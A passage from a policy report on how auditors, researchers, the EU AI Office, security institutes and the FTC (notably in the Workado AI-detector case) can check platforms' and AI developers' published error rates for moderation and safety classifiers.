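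A checker can avoid the search by sending its own harmful items to the filter. This takes a few hundred items instead of a few hundred thousand, but it measures recall on the checker's items, which may be easier or harder to catch than what users send. That is often acceptable for misuse classifiers, because a skilled tester can imitate a determined attacker. It works less well for a social media platform, where the aim is to measure how much of the existing bullying or fraud gets through.

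### What auditors have tested under the DSA

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The EU's audit rules, which Holistic AI quotes on its website, require auditors to assess whether published information is "free from material error or omission". As written, this requirement covers the accuracy, precision and recall that platforms now report.

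*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how auditors dealt with transparency in the first 19 audit reports, which came out in late 2024. Some auditors found problems. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, judged that the platform had broken its reporting duty, partly because it had left out error rates for its automated systems. Deloitte applied the retailer Zalando's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. Deloitte couldn't reach a conclusion on LinkedIn, which had no documented list of the systems and steps behind its figures.

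However, Zornetta found limited evidence that auditors had tested anything beyond what the platforms gave them. Comparing a published precision of 96% with the platform's internal record can reveal a copying error, but not an unrepresentative test set or careless labeling.

X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, treats the switch as an apparent attempt to reset the process after a critical first audit. In its report, published by X (2025), BDO quotes the duty to give indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, lists 11 audit procedures, none of which mentions those indicators, and concludes that X complied. X may well have added the missing error rates by then, but the audit provides no assurance that they were right.

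KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, for 23 services, some of which KPMG audits itself. The share of negative opinions on the basic reporting duty fell from 31% to 22%, but auditors still commented that some reports lacked accuracy and error-rate indicators for automated moderation, or didn't match the platform's internal data. Auditors do therefore notice missing metrics and mismatched numbers, but it is much less clear that any of them had people relabel a sample of posts, which testing a classifier's precision would require.

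An auditor could check a stated precision of 96% to within about two percentage points by relabelling 400 randomly chosen flags, which would not be expensive. Both rounds of audits came before the Commission's template, which gives auditors more specific figures to test.

A harder problem is that auditors often have to judge a platform by its own standards. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had defined benchmarks for their own compliance. TikTok's "recall" of 93.8% is probably the share of removals made by automation, and an auditor who accepted that definition could confirm the figure as correct. Auditors could do better if the Commission defined the metrics and the set of items used to calculate them. Platforms would still choose and pay the auditors, which is a reason for someone else to repeat a few of the checks.

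### Researchers, the AI Office and security institutes

Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data from the same platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. The law's recitals mention data on the accuracy and testing of moderation algorithms, so a request for scores and labels seems possible. Researchers have no client to please and can publish what they find. But they need approval for each project, and platforms can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create security risks. Researchers also choose topics that interest them, and few would want to measure the same platform's error rates every six months.

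It is also hard to judge how well this access works. According to KPMG, auditors gave no negative opinions on Article 40 in the second round, but their testing was limited and the Commission still had investigations open.

For the most capable AI models, the AI Office could use its enforcement powers to obtain item-level results and run its own tests. Recall would be fairly simple to measure, because the office could write or commission harmful requests. To measure the FPR, it would need a large set of ordinary requests, either from the provider's logs or from a collection the office maintained. The office could perhaps keep the details private and confirm only that a provider's figures had passed a check.

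Government AI security institutes, such as the UK's, have more experience attacking safeguards. They can also handle weapons-related material that a university or accounting firm would rather not handle. This makes them the best candidates for testing recall on attacks that the developer hasn't seen, but they generally depend on developers for access. They would also have to measure recall, since their usual tests measure only how much effort an attack takes.

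An institute could produce a comparable figure by running a few hundred secret requests through each new version of a filter. It would have to replace the requests regularly, because the developer would usually see them.

### The Workado case

Regulators could also let providers publish what they like and penalise those who can't support their claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, took this approach with Workado, a company that sold a detector for AI-written text. Such a detector is the same kind of classifier as a safety filter and makes the same two kinds of error.

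Workado advertised that its detector could tell human from AI-written text "with 98.3% accuracy". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company hadn't built or tested the underlying model. Norwegian students had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from the students' results on academic text, although it sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also published much worse results for non-academic text.

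| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised accuracy | 98.3% | Accuracy on academic text |
| Best result on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% | Accuracy |
| AI-written non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% | Recall |

The FTC then mixed up two of these measures itself. Its announcement of the proposed settlement gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, but that figure is the recall. In its complaint, the FTC also said that on AI-written marketing text the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss". If half of the test texts were human-written, and both results came from the same test, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. The FTC could have given both error rates to show that the detector was far worse than advertised but still far better than chance.

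The FTC settled the case with an order that became final in August 2025. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detection products without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports for several years. The order included no fine, but Workado could face civil penalties if it breaks the terms, as Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) explains.

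The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Workado to keep nearly all the records a checker needs. These include the data behind any test it relies on, the share of each class in that data, and statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong decisions. Workado must also keep documents on how it prevented training and test data from overlapping, and on why the test data suit the product's expected uses. The order doesn't specifically mention thresholds, but they would probably count as part of the testing protocol.

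The public won't see most of this. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence for a claim online within a day of making it. The final order omits this duty, though its definitions still refer to a "Public Statement" provision. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also asked that Workado publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient.

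### Penalties compared with a reporting duty

Penalties for unsupported claims put little burden on honest companies, and regulators don't have to choose a metric or define harm in advance. The FTC also didn't have to run any tests, because the students' results were already online.

That last advantage would rarely apply to safety filters. When Anthropic said that a new classifier blocked one attack technique in over 99% of cases, the figure came from its own test, and outsiders had nothing to compare it with. A regulator can demand the evidence, but it first needs some reason to suspect the claim. Enforcement is also slow. Workado had been advertising the detector since at least November 2022, almost three years before the final order.

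The bigger weakness is that regulators can penalize only what companies choose to say. Workado can comply by selling its detector without any performance figures, and it says in its notice to customers that it has stopped making the accuracy claims. Those customers are better off without a false number, but they still don't know how often the detector is wrong. AI developers could likewise publish nothing about their filters.

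A reporting duty prevents this kind of silence, but Zalando's figures show that companies can get mandatory numbers wrong too. The two approaches would probably work best together. Large providers would have to state an operating point and keep records like those in the Workado order, and a regulator would pick a few providers each year for a recount. Providers would face penalties for figures their own records didn't support. The recount wouldn't necessarily need a large staff, since Xiao, working alone, corrected all 21 of DonkeyRail's published operating points. Relabelling the items and searching for missed harm would take much more work, so the regulator might do that only for the filters where a miss matters most.
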